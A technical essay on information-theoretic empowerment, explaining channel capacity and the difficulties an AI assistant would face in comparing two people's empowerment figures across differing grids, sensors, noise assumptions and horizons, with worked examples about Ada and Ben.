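# Comparing people's empowerment in bits

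## What empowerment in bits measures and why an AI might compare it

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent's actions can influence what it senses next. It is measured in bits, a unit of information, whether the agent is a bacterium, a robot or a person. Computer scientists devised it in 2005 to give artificial agents a sensible goal when nobody had set them a task. Some researchers now propose that an AI system should raise the empowerment of the people it serves. An AI that serves more than one person would then have a figure for each of them in the same unit, so comparing the figures would be an obvious step.

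### Two buttons and a lamp

For example, a panel might have two buttons and a lamp. The left button turns the lamp red and the right button turns it green, so someone who sees only the lamp can tell which button a visitor pressed. If the visitor was equally likely to press either, the lamp's color gives one bit of information about the choice, enough to answer a yes-or-no question with even odds. If the panel were rewired so that both buttons turned the lamp red, its color would give zero bits.

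Mutual information extends this to any pair of linked variables. Write $X$ for the button and $Y$ for the colour:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}p(y\mid x')\,p(x')}$$

The fraction compares how likely a colour is after a particular button with how likely it is overall. If the button makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero. An equivalent form is $I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$, where $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. This is an observer's uncertainty about the lamp before she knows which button the visitor pressed, minus her uncertainty afterwards.

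Mutual information depends on the visitor's habits as well as on the wiring. If he presses the left button nine times in ten, it falls to 0.47 bits, because the observer would usually have been right to guess red anyway. Channel capacity is the most mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can produce, so it depends only on the panel. For the sound panel it is 1 bit, which the visitor reaches by pressing each button half the time.

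Faults lower the capacity. If the lamp shows the wrong colour one time in ten, the capacity is 0.53 bits, and if it shows the wrong colour half the time, the capacity is zero. Pressing both buttons equally often doesn't always reach the capacity. If the left button always gives red, but the right button gives green only half the time and red otherwise, pressing them equally often gives 0.311 bits. Pressing the right button two times in five gives 0.322 bits, which is the capacity.

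Shannon proved that a sender who uses a noisy channel enough times can send information at any rate below its capacity, with an error rate as low as she likes. A capacity of 0.53 bits per press therefore means that a thousand presses can convey roughly 530 yes-or-no answers. Shannon's result depends on repeated use, so it doesn't apply to a visitor who presses once. People face many of their situations only once, so a fractional figure for a person is better read as a score than as a count of options.

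### From a panel to a person

Now let the buttons stand for everything an agent can do over the next few steps, and let the lamp stand for whatever the agent senses at the end of them. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, made this substitution for artificial agents. If $A^n_t$ is a sequence of $n$ actions that starts at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is the reading of the agent's sensor $n$ steps later, then

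$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a^n_t)} I(A^n_t;\,S_{t+n}).$$

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to later sensed outcomes. It depends on the situation, the action set (the actions open to the agent), the sensor (which outcomes count as different) and the horizon $n$ (how many steps ahead to look). It does not depend on what the agent actually does, because capacity is a maximum over all the ways the agent could act.

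The formula simplifies when there is no noise, meaning each action sequence leads to exactly one sensed outcome. Knowing the actions then removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so the term $H(S\mid A)$ is zero. Empowerment is then the largest possible value of $H(S)$, which occurs when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely. With $k$ distinguishable outcomes, empowerment is therefore $\log_2 k$ bits. Two outcomes give 1 bit, eight give 3, and each doubling of $k$ adds 1 bit.

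The count is of distinct outcomes, which can be far fewer than the available actions. The same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv noted in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* that an agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same perceived result has no control at all. They also calculated empowerment for an agent on an open grid that senses its own position and can stay put or step to one of four neighbouring cells. In $n$ steps it can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences but only 61 final positions, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or about 5.93 bits. Once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero.

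Empowerment counts only the effects that an agent can itself sense. Klyubin and colleagues imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, that control adds nothing to your empowerment, even though the surgeon can see it. They adopted this rule for simplicity, so that nobody has to judge the agent's influence from what they call a "god's eye view".

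### What "universal" meant in 2005

In their 2005 papers, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity that could replace many specialized ones. A bacterium does better where there is more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status has more choice of mates, and a person with money in the bank can do more things. Players of the board game Othello already had a version of the idea called mobility, the number of moves open to a player. The researchers saw the same feature in all of these examples, the ability to do many different things if one wanted to, and they hypothesized that a function measuring it would work for every species.

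Klyubin and colleagues call the measure universal, meaning that it suits any sensorimotor apparatus and does not depend on the task. They write that an agent can calculate it from its own sensor and actuator data, without anyone outside assigning meaning to the states. These claims concern where the formula applies. Neither paper claims that three bits for a bacterium are as much control as three bits for a chimpanzee. Similarly, a teacher can compute a percentage for any exam, but two students who score 80 percent on different exams may know very different amounts.

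The 2005 work comes closest to comparing bodies in two experiments with simulated evolution. The agent moves on a grid with a signal source at its centre. In the first experiment, Klyubin and colleagues fixed the agent's movements and evolved its sensor, using four-step empowerment (less a tiny penalty for each sampling point) as the fitness score. The best sensor for an agent that started at the source scored 4.32 bits, and the best for one that started twenty cells away along both axes scored 2.81. In the second, they fixed a sensor with 16 states and evolved the movements. The best bodies scored exactly 4 bits near the source and again 2.81 far from it. When the experimenters allowed longer jumps, agents at all six starting points reached 4 bits.

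These comparisons make sense because every candidate was in the same world and had the same four steps. But the top scores were set by limits that the experimenters chose. The score of 4.32 bits is $\log_2 20$, and 20 was the largest number of sampling points they allowed a sensor to have. The score of 4 bits is $\log_2 16$, and 16 was the number of states in the sensor they had fixed. Two quite different bodies can both reach the same limit.

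In a later review, *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) make the stronger claim that one can still compute a "comparable empowerment value" even if an agent's morphology changes completely, and that one can in principle compare the average empowerment of different organisms. Their example is a digital organism that a researcher revisits after several generations to see whether a new sensor has left it more empowered. Comparing one lineage before and after a change, in one simulated world, is much easier than comparing two strangers. They also warn that when continuous readings are sorted into bins, the binning must stay the same throughout for the resulting values to be comparable. Measuring empowerment in bits is therefore not enough by itself to make two values comparable.

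### Turning the measure toward people

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) has a robot measure a human's empowerment, whereas the agent in the 2005 work measured its own. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself, but a robot would need a good grasp of language to apply a word like "harm", so Salge and Polani wanted a numerical substitute. For the first law, they proposed that the robot choose its actions to raise the human's empowerment, meaning the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the human's sensors. In the simplest version, the robot predicts the situation that would follow each action open to it, computes the human's empowerment there and takes the action with the highest value.

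In one simulation, a laser beam stops a person from passing but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the robot blocks it and she can walk through. Her empowerment is low when the robot stands right beside her and gets in her way. When the robot is far away, its position makes no difference to her empowerment. A robot that moves to where her empowerment is higher therefore looks protective and considerate, though it has no concept of protection or consideration.

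Computing a person's empowerment does require a model of her, though. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the robot must distinguish the human from her surroundings and know what she can do and how she perceives the world. They call the horizon the central free parameter of the computation and note that the choice of human sensors strongly affects which of her capacities the robot will protect. An agent measuring its own empowerment gets its actions and sensors from its own body, but a designer or learning algorithm has to specify the person's, so the resulting value in bits is the empowerment of the person as modeled.

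Salge and Polani consider one human at a time, but they already doubt that all bits are equally valuable. Besides human empowerment, they define a measure of how much the human's actions can influence what the robot senses, which gives the robot a reason to stay within her reach. They expect a bit of human empowerment to be more valuable than a bit of this second measure. They discuss a weighted sum of their measures but worry that the weights would be arbitrary. They conjecture that a long enough horizon would solve this problem, since a robot that keeps itself working and responsive serves the human's own empowerment in the long run. That might settle how to trade the robot's interests against one person's, but it doesn't help compare two people, who would still have separate long-run figures.

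### Ada and Ben

Ada and Ben live in identical rooms, 8 m by 8 m. Each can reliably reach any spot in the time allowed, and the AI's model tracks only their positions. If each floor is divided into one-metre squares, each person has 64 distinguishable outcomes, so both have $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits of empowerment.

If clutter limits Ada to 4 of her squares and Ben to 16 of his, she has 2 bits and he has 4. Their shared assistant has time for only one job. It can clear enough of Ada's floor to give her 8 squares, which is 3 bits, or it can clear Ben's room entirely and restore his 6 bits. A cautious rule, such as "act only if somebody gains and nobody loses", permits either job but gives no basis for choosing between them. To choose based on empowerment, the assistant has to compare the two people, which it can do in three ways.

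- It can compare levels, asking who has more. A rule to help whoever has least sends it to Ada, who has 2 bits against Ben's 4.
- It can compare differences, asking who gains more. A rule to raise the total sends it to Ben, who gains 2 bits where Ada would gain 1.
- It can compare ratios, asking how many times more one person has than the other. Ben has twice Ada's bits. A rule that nobody may have more than twice anybody else's would forbid clearing his room, since that leaves him with three times hers.

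The ratio is the easiest of these to misread because bits are logarithmic. Ben has twice as many bits as Ada but four times as many squares. Each added bit doubles the number of outcomes, so Ada's step from 4 squares to 8 counts as much as a step from 32 to 64 would for Ben. Someone who thinks Ada's step matters more, because she has so little room, disagrees with using a logarithmic scale, and better measurement won't settle that disagreement.

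Each comparison is also sensitive to different errors. Suppose the assistant's model adds 3 bits to Ada's figure in every situation, an error called a shift. She now has 5 bits to Ben's 4, so the assistant would help Ben under the rule to help whoever has least. The ratio also changes, but her gain is still 1 bit. Suppose instead that the model multiplies all her figures by 3, an error called a scale factor. Her increase from 2 bits to 3 becomes an increase from 6 to 9. That gain of 3 is larger than Ben's 2, so the assistant would now help Ada under the rule to raise the total. The levels and the ratio are wrong too. If the same scale factor applied to both people, all three comparisons would come out as before, while the same shift for both would change only the ratio.

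In the uncluttered rooms, Ada's 6 bits and Ben's 6 bits mean the same thing because the floors, the time allowed, the sensed feature and the size of the squares all match. But the assistant may not model Ben the same way it models Ada. If it used a finer grid for his floor alone, his figure would rise even though nothing in the room had changed. An assistant that gets 6 bits for one person and 8 for another has to know whether the second person can do more or whether its model of him is only more detailed.

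## How actions are divided and how finely outcomes are sensed

Designers have a lot of freedom in defining a person's action set and sensor, so two designers who watched the same person in the same room could easily define them differently. Some of those differences don't change the person's calculated empowerment.

### Differences that don't matter

Empowerment depends only on the probability that each action leads to each outcome. These probabilities form a table with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. Renaming or reordering the rows or columns doesn't change empowerment, so it makes no difference whether a model describes an action as "go to the window" or "move four squares north."

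Duplicate actions don't change empowerment either. If Ada's list has both "walk to the window" and "stroll to the window", and both leave her in the same square, someone who later sees her square can't tell which one she did, so listing both adds nothing. An action that picks between two others by coin toss also adds nothing, since Ada could already toss a coin to choose between them.

Duplicate actions raise a plain count of options and can sharply lower the mutual information computed with all actions equally likely, but they don't change the capacity. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state while the last leads to another. If the agent picks uniformly at random, the outcome gives about 0.08 bits of information about its choice. The capacity is 1 bit, because the maximization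 gives the last action half the probability. Duplicates also accumulate over several steps. In another of the paper's examples, an agent with two actions has 32 five-step sequences, most of which end in a state it can't leave. Picking sequences uniformly at random gives it the equivalent of 1.14 distinct outcomes, while the capacity stays at 2 outcomes, or 1 bit, however many steps it takes.

The best argument for using capacity to compare people is that near-duplicate actions don't distort it. Any realistic list of human actions will contain many near-duplicates, and no designer will remove them equally well from two people's lists.

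Sensing outcomes in finer detail raises the figure only if the person's own choices affect that detail. If Ada's sensor recorded the weather as well as her position, each of her 64 squares would split into wet and dry versions, making 128 outcomes. She would still have 6 bits, because nothing she does affects the rain.

How actions are divided therefore affects empowerment only through the outcomes. Splitting "go to the window" into "stand left of the window" and "stand right of the window" raises Ada's empowerment if her sensor distinguishes the two positions, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Most of the difficulty in comparing people comes from the sensor.

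### Ceilings and coarser sensors

The lengths of the two lists cap the figure. With $|\mathcal A|$ actions and $|\mathcal S|$ outcomes,

$$\mathfrak{E}\le\min\big(\log_2|\mathcal A|,\ \log_2|\mathcal S|\big).$$

A choice among $|\mathcal A|$ actions can convey at most $\log_2|\mathcal A|$ bits, and a reading with $k$ possible values can carry at most $\log_2 k$ bits. Over $T$ steps, the cap from actions becomes $T\log_2|\mathcal A|$. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give the same cap for a person who adjusts each action to what has happened so far.

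Suppose Ada uses a powered chair with 32 preset destinations, while Ben can walk to any of 64 squares. Her empowerment is at most 5 bits, and his is 6. The difference is real if Ada can only go to the presets. But if the designer listed only 32 of her possible actions, the difference is an artefact, and once she can reach every listed destination, clearing more of her floor won't raise her measured empowerment.

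A sensor can also be too fine. In their 2013 review, Salge, Glackin and Polani imagine an agent that senses every action it has ever taken. Each sequence of actions then produces a different outcome, so empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of sequences, whatever situation the agent is in. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful and all-knowing that every situation looks equally good to them. Such a sensor also lets duplicate actions increase empowerment, because walking to the window and strolling there become different outcomes.

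Between these extremes, the data-processing inequality gives a firm ordering. Let $S$ be a fine reading and $S'$ a coarser one that somebody could work out from $S$ alone, perhaps with some random error. There are two ways to split the information that the pair of readings carries about the action:

$$I(A;S,S')=I(A;S)+I(A;S'\mid S)=I(A;S')+I(A;S\mid S').$$

The term $I(A;S'\mid S)$ is zero because someone who already has the fine reading learns nothing more about the action from the coarse one. The term $I(A;S\mid S')$ can't be negative. So $I(A;S')\le I(A;S)$ for every way of choosing actions. The same inequality holds for the maximum, so making a sensor coarser never raises a person's measured empowerment.

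The proof applies only when the coarse reading can be worked out from the fine one. A reading in one-metre squares can be worked out from one in half-metre squares, since four half-metre squares make up each one-metre square. It can't be worked out from 70-centimetre squares, or from one-metre squares shifted by half a metre, so in those cases either grid may give the higher figure. The proof also assumes that people choose their actions in advance, whereas they watch what happens and adjust. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues face this problem when they trace information from a person's goal through her actions to what happens. They replace the plain inequality with directed information, which counts only the influence that runs forward from actions to later outcomes.

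Even when everyone is given the same grid, the figures aren't quite comparable, because they depend on where each person stands relative to the cell boundaries. The 2013 review gives the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with a sensor that rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.0 the agent can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has no empowerment. At 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit. If Ada stood at 1.0 and Ben at 1.5 in identical corridors, Ben would appear to have a choice and Ada none. The error is smaller for people who can move further. Someone who can cover 8.4 metres of corridor touches 9 or 10 one-metre cells, depending on where the stretch begins, a difference of only 0.15 bits.

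Fitting the grid to each person separately is worse because it can hide the differences between people. One technique in the review resizes the bins so that each holds about the same number of observations. If an assistant fitted 16 such bins to Ada's movements within two metres and another 16 to Ben's within twenty, both would score 4 bits.

### One room on two grids

Suppose the assistant divides Ada's floor into half-metre squares and keeps one-metre squares for Ben. Their rooms are still identical, and both can reach any spot. Ada now has 256 distinguishable outcomes, or 8 bits, while Ben still has 64, or 6 bits. The 2-bit gap comes entirely from the grid, since each of Ben's squares contains four of Ada's and $\log_2 4=2$.

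If the assistant gives each of them a second room of the same size, Ada goes to 512 squares and Ben to 128, so both gain 1 bit. The same is true if clutter leaves Ada only four clear one-metre squares. These make 16 half-metre squares, so the finer grid gives her 4 bits instead of 2, and doubling her clear floor still adds 1 bit. Here the finer grid adds 2 bits to her total without changing the gain from doubling the floor.

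The shift depends on both people being able to use the finer squares. Suppose Ada and Ben are unsteady on their feet and can stop only at points a metre apart, where there is something to hold on to. Each has 64 stopping points, and so 6 bits. The assistant then fits handrails in both rooms, so that each person can stop every half metre and has 256 stopping points. Ada's points all count as distinct outcomes, so her figure rises to 8 bits. Ben's fall four to a square, so the assistant still counts 64 outcomes and his figure stays at 6 bits.

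| Situation | Ada, half-metre squares | Ben, one-metre squares |
|---|---|---|
| One room, any spot in reach | 256 outcomes, 8 bits | 64 outcomes, 6 bits |
| Two rooms, any spot in reach | 512 outcomes, 9 bits | 128 outcomes, 7 bits |
| One room, stops a metre apart | 64 outcomes, 6 bits | 64 outcomes, 6 bits |
| One room, with handrails | 256 outcomes, 8 bits | 64 outcomes, 6 bits |

The same handrails add 2 bits to Ada's empowerment score and none to Ben's. Their scores were equal before the assistant fitted the handrails, so a designer who checked that identical people in identical rooms got identical scores would have found nothing wrong. The difference between the grids affects the scores only when someone gains an ability that one grid can register and the other can't.

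A finer grid can also record a smaller gain than a coarser one. By the data-processing inequality, merging squares into larger ones can't raise a person's empowerment, but it can raise the measured change in her empowerment. Suppose a person can shuffle between the four half-metre squares that make up a single one-metre square. She swaps this ability for a powered chair that docks at four fixed points, one in each corner of the room. On the half-metre grid she has four possible outcomes both before and after the swap, so she gains nothing. On the one-metre grid she goes from one possible outcome to four, a gain of 2 bits.

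The right size for the squares is hard to determine. Ada's room gives her 12.6 bits with ten-centimetre squares and 19.3 bits with one-centimetre squares. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people's goals are coarse compared with their environments, since we care whether a room is clean but not where each dust particle is. That is a reason to stop refining the grid at some point, but a watchmaker at her bench would stop at a much finer grid than Ada would.

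### Continuous movement and assumed noise

Treating position as a continuous quantity avoids the need for a grid, but without noise it makes the capacity infinite. A person who could place a cup at exactly the point she chose, with an observer who could read that point exactly, could encode a whole library in the decimal digits of its position. Real hands and eyes aren't that exact, but a simulation without noise nearly is. Every action in it leads to its own outcome, so the computed empowerment always equals its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to their simulations by hand. They describe this as "modeling limited action or sensoric resolution", which is also what a grid does.

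The simplest case has a formula. Let the outcome be the action's effect plus Gaussian noise (random error with a bell-shaped distribution), and put a limit on the average size of the actions. Then

$$\mathfrak{E}=\tfrac12\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR}),$$

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the part the person controls divided by the variance of the noise. Because these are variances, doubling the strength of the person's actions multiplies the ratio by four.

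Suppose Ada and Ben each use a chair that rolls along a corridor, typically by about 1.6 metres, and stops near the point they wanted. For Ada, the assistant assumes a typical error of 10 centimetres, so her signal-to-noise ratio is about 255 and she has 4 bits. For Ben, the assistant has less information and assumes a cautious 3.2 metres, so his ratio is 0.25 and he has 0.16 bits. A stronger motor would double the range of either chair. It would raise Ada's ratio to 1,020 and add 1.00 bit, and raise Ben's to 1 and add 0.34 bits. If the two chairs are identical, the difference in assumed error is the only reason the same motor adds nearly three times as many bits for Ada.

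The effect of a wrong noise level on a person's figure depends on the size of the ratio. When the ratio is large, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, and halving the typical error adds about 1 bit to the figure in every situation, so gains barely change. When the ratio is well below 1, the figure is roughly 0.72 times the ratio, so halving the typical error multiplies the figure, and every gain in it, by about four. A wrong noise level therefore distorts the gains of people with little control much more than those of people with precise control.

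Changing units does not change measured empowerment as long as the noise is converted too. Measuring the corridor in feet multiplies the signal and the noise by the same amount, so their ratio stays the same. If a designer sets the noise to 1 in whatever units the data arrive in, the ratio depends on the units.

The limit on the size of actions is another setting, and it can change who comes out ahead even when it is the same for everybody. When a person controls several independent directions of movement, the capacity is

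$$\max_{P_1,P_2,\dots}\ \sum_i\tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma_iP_i),\qquad \sum_iP_i\le P,$$

where $P$ is the total effort available, $P_i$ is the share spent on direction $i$, and $\sigma_i$ is how much a unit of effort there raises the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose Ada controls one direction with strength 10 and Ben controls two with strength 4 each. With $P=0.5$, Ada has 1.29 bits and Ben has 1.00. With $P=4$, Ada has 2.68 and Ben has 3.17. At low effort only the strongest direction counts, and at higher effort it pays to have several.

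Salge, Glackin and Polani describe the same reversal between states of a single simulated pendulum, whose controller always moves toward higher empowerment. Under a low cap on power, the controller swings the pendulum up and balances it. Under a higher cap, hanging at the bottom has high enough empowerment that the controller leaves it there. They suspected that a hard limit on each action, such as a range of accelerations, would suit a robot better than a cap on average power, but knew of no direct way to compute the capacity under such a limit when there are several directions and correlated noise.

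### Whose sensor counts

The 2005 definition uses the agent's own sensor, and Salge and Polani kept that rule when they had a robot compute a human's empowerment. An assistant could instead use its own view of the world, as in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). There, the human and the robot have no separate observations, and the robot tries to increase the information that the human's actions carry about future states of the whole scene. An effect then counts toward the human's empowerment even if she would never notice it.

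Whether outcomes are measured with the assistant's sensors or the person's own makes little difference for someone who sees everything the assistant sees, but a large difference for someone who doesn't. Suppose Ada can still walk to any of her 256 half-metre squares but has lost most of her sight, and can only tell by touch which of 16 two-metre zones she is in. Her empowerment is 8 bits measured with the assistant's cameras and 4 bits measured with her own senses. The data-processing inequality guarantees that the camera figure is at least as high as the figure from her own senses, provided that what she perceives depends only on what the cameras record.

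The measured value of help also depends on whose sensor is used. Textured floor strips that let her tell 64 one-metre squares apart would raise her empowerment from 4 bits to 6 when measured with her own sensor. They would add nothing when measured with the cameras, since she could reach no new place. Handrails that let an unsteady person stop at finer intervals raise the camera figure, but not the figure from her own sensor if she can't feel the difference. An assistant that uses its own sensor therefore undervalues aids to perception. Using the person's sensor instead undervalues aids to movement for people who perceive poorly.

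There are decent arguments for measuring outcomes with either the person's own sensor or the assistant's. Control that you can't perceive is hard to use, because you don't find out whether you did what you meant to. But people also care about effects they never see. Somebody who posts a letter wants it to arrive, and her power to make it arrive doesn't depend on seeing the recipient open it. Using her own sensor leaves out that power, while using the assistant's credits her with control she may not know she has.

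Empowerment depends on what an agent senses before it acts as well as afterward. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes an agent on an unbounded grid that can move in four directions. The agent has 2 bits if it knows where it is, because its four moves have four predictable results, and zero if it has no idea where it is, because it can't predict the coordinates it will end up with. Zero seems too low for a person who can't see where she is standing, since she still knows that a step forward takes her one step forward. A sensor that recorded how far and in which direction she had moved, instead of her coordinates, would restore the 2 bits.

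The same study is relevant to impaired movement. Salge and colleagues placed three simulated bodies in identical small worlds of earth blocks. One could climb a single block, one couldn't climb, and one could fly. For 1,000 turns, each chose moves to raise its own estimated empowerment. The climber usually built staircases, the flyer cleared blocks out of its way, and the non-climber mostly stayed where it was because it couldn't get out of any hole it dug. On each turn, the researchers also estimated how much empowerment the other two bodies would have had in the same spot. The climber and the flyer mostly had more empowerment in the worlds they had built than the other bodies would have had there. The non-climber had less than the others would have had, even in the world it had arranged.

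Those comparisons are sound, unlike comparing Ada with Ben on different grids, because all three bodies had the same number of steps and the same sensor, which recorded only location. A lower figure therefore came from the body. Even so, the non-climber's figure was generous, because it included places that body could reach by digging down but could never come back up from.

Giving everyone the same standard list of actions to make their figures comparable would be a mistake. Suppose Ada uses a wheelchair in a house with 64 squares on each of two floors. Her empowerment is 6 bits when calculated from the actions she can actually take, and a lift would raise it to 7. The standard list includes climbing stairs, so it would put her at 7 bits even without the lift, and installing one would appear to add nothing.

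### Methods of computation and their settings

The figures so far came from counting or a short formula. A working system usually has to estimate the capacity, and each estimation method adds its own assumptions.

The standard method for a finite table is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm of 1972. It starts with all actions equally likely. It then scores each action by how far its outcomes stand out from the overall mix,

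$$d_k(a)=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}p(s\mid a')\,p_k(a')},$$

multiplies each action's probability by $2^{d_k(a)}$, rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1, and repeats. On the panel whose left button always gives red and whose right button gives green half the time, the left button scores 0.415 in the first round and the right button 0.208. The right button's share falls from 50 percent to 46 and then to 44, on its way to 40. The estimate climbs from 0.311 bits to 0.317 and 0.320, on its way to 0.322.

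The highest score in any round is an upper bound on the capacity and the average score is a lower bound, so the gap between them limits how far off the estimate can be. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran the algorithm until a check of this kind put the error below a hundred-millionth of a nat (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On small tables, the method therefore adds almost no error that could favor one person over another. But the tables don't stay small. When outcomes are continuous, Jung and colleagues replace the sum with an average over random samples, and the work in each round grows with the square of the number of action sequences. The agent on the open grid has 3,125 five-step sequences, which make about 9.8 million pairs, and the calculation for each pair is repeated for every sample.

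Sparse sampling reduces the computation needed in worlds without noise. Salge and colleagues considered sequences of fifteen steps with twelve possible actions at each, which makes about 15 quadrillion sequences. They tried 1,000 at random, counted the distinct places where these ended, and took the logarithm. The estimate is too low whenever random sequences rarely reach some outcomes. They approximate the expected number of outcomes found in $m$ tries as $|\mathcal S|-\sum_s(1-p(s))^m$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of possible outcomes and $p(s)$ is the chance that a random sequence ends in $s$. Suppose Ada and Ben can each reach ten outcomes. Ada's are equally likely under random sampling, while 91 percent of Ben's random sequences end in one outcome and 1 percent end in each of the other nine. Both should score 3.3 bits. With 100 tries, Ada does, but Ben scores about 2.7.

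Salge and colleagues rather like this bias toward outcomes that many sequences lead to, because those outcomes are harder to lose when something blocks the way. In a comparison between people, it is a hidden penalty on anyone whose options depend on one particular route, such as the only step-free way out of a building. The estimates also vary randomly. In one of their experiments, the candidate moves led to between 55 and 65 reachable places, a range of 0.24 bits, and they note that sampling error could easily change the moves' ranking.

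Gaussian approximations are faster still. They treat the effect of actions as a linear function plus Gaussian noise, so the formula for several directions applies, and they need a noise level and a cap on effort. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) still starts from this formulation. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) replace the linear function with neural networks that predict the average and spread of the next state. Their method needs the components of the state and the action to be statistically independent. They seldom are in real data, so the paper includes a proposal for another network to transform the data first. The method was tested on a simulated pendulum, where that step wasn't necessary.

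The straight-line assumption fits a chair rolling along a corridor much better than it fits a locked door. A key opens up a whole room at once, and Salge, Glackin and Polani note that the Gaussian method blurs sudden new options like this. The method will therefore understate the gain to a person who mostly needs doors opened. *AvE* (2020), an early attempt at assistance through empowerment, goes further and replaces the capacity with a proxy that is fast enough to compute for people to try the assistant in a simulated control task. A proxy can rank one person's situations well enough to be useful without giving a number of bits that can be compared with another person's.

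All of these methods take the probabilities as given, but an assistant has to learn them by watching people. When it has seen little of someone, it can't predict the results of his actions well, and the calculation treats that uncertainty as noise unless the designer separates it from real randomness. If Ben moved in last week and the assistant's predictions for him have twice the typical error of its predictions for Ada, he will score about 1 bit lower than she does at high signal-to-noise ratios, though he can do everything she can. The 2013 review leaves open how to tell real randomness from what the model hasn't learned yet. Jung and colleagues predict several steps ahead by feeding each predicted average into the next prediction, which tends to understate the spread of the results and so make scores too high rather than too low. They consider the error negligible over the three to five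 steps they use.

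## How far ahead the measure looks

Empowerment also depends on the horizon, so two people's figures can mean different things even if they have the same action set and the same sensor. According to the 2013 review, somebody locked in a small room can have the same empowerment over a single step as somebody in an open field. If each can stay put or move one square in any of four directions, each has five possible outcomes, or 2.32 bits. Suppose the locked room is three squares by three and the prisoner starts in the middle. Over two steps, he can reach 9 squares (3.17 bits) and the person in the field can reach 13 (3.70 bits). Over ten steps, he still has 3.17 bits, while the person in the field can reach 221 squares (7.79 bits).

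When Klyubin and colleagues calculated five-step empowerment in a 10-by-10 maze, the values ran from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, meaning the worst cell gave access to 11 cells and the best to 46. Cells with higher empowerment also tended to be closer, on average, to every other cell, so a short horizon gave some information about the whole maze. This only works if the rest of the world resembles the part within reach, because a locked front door six steps away doesn't affect a five-step figure.

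### The final state or the whole path

These figures all use a single sensor reading at the end of the sequence. A designer could instead read the sensor after every step and count the influence on the whole path:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{final}}=\max I(A^n;S_n),\qquad \mathfrak{E}_{\text{path}}=\max I(A^n;S_1,\dots,S_n).$$

The path figure is never smaller than the final-state figure, because the final state is part of the path. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a path version in which the person can adjust her actions as she goes. Without noise, this version equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths.

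Suppose a person chooses among $m$ options at each of $n$ steps, and the sensor records every choice. There are $m^n$ possible paths, so the path figure is $n\log_2 m$ bits. If Ada picks one of 4 radio stations every hour, she has 16 bits over 8 hours and 32 bits over 16. If her assistant finds 4 more stations, she gains 8 bits over 8 hours and 16 bits over 16. Doubling the horizon doubles both her path figure and any gain in it, so the horizon is a scale factor. The final-state figure depends only on the last station, so she has 2 bits at any horizon and the new stations add 1 bit.

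For someone who walks one square per step on an open grid, the final-state figure grows slowly with the horizon. The walker can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ squares in $n$ steps, as before, so the figure goes from 2.32 bits at one step to 5.93 at five and 7.79 at ten. Once the horizon is fairly long, doubling it adds about 2 bits, so for this walker lengthening the horizon is closer to adding a constant to the figure.

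Ben is the walker. Ada uses a fast chair and is in a room of 25 squares. She can reach any square in one step, but she can't leave the room.

| Steps | Ada, final state | Ben, final state | Ada, whole path | Ben, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.64 bits | 2.32 bits | 4.64 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 3 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 13.93 | 6.97 |
| 4 | 4.64 | 5.36 | 18.58 | 9.29 |
| 10 | 4.64 | 7.79 | 46.44 | 23.22 |

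When empowerment is measured by final state, Ada has more than Ben at one and two steps, the same at three and less from four onwards. An assistant that helps whoever has less would therefore help Ben if it looked two steps ahead and Ada if it looked five. When empowerment is measured by whole path, Ada has exactly twice Ben's bits at every horizon, because she has 25 choices per step and he has 5.

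Counting paths gives odd results for confined people. The prisoner in the nine-square room can take 985,605 different ten-step paths, which is 19.9 bits, while the person in the field can take about 9.8 million, which is 23.2 bits. However long the horizon, the prisoner's figure in bits stays above 83 percent of the free person's, because pacing back and forth counts as much as going somewhere. Counting final states handles the prisoner much better, but it leaves out whatever happens along the way. If Ada chooses her own dinner every evening for a month, her state at the end of the month may not reflect those choices.

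The two versions agree when the final state records the whole path. If Ada writes one of 32 characters at each step and the sensor reads the whole page at the end, she has 5 bits per step under either version. The choice between them matters most when a person's influence leaves no trace in the final state.

### Steps, clocks and computing budgets

A comparison between people should use a horizon in seconds or days rather than steps, because one person's steps may take longer than another's. Suppose Ada and Ben both walk on the open grid, but Ada needs two seconds for each square and Ben needs one. With five steps each, both have 5.93 bits. With ten seconds each, Ada still has 5.93 bits but Ben has 7.79, because he can do more in the same time.

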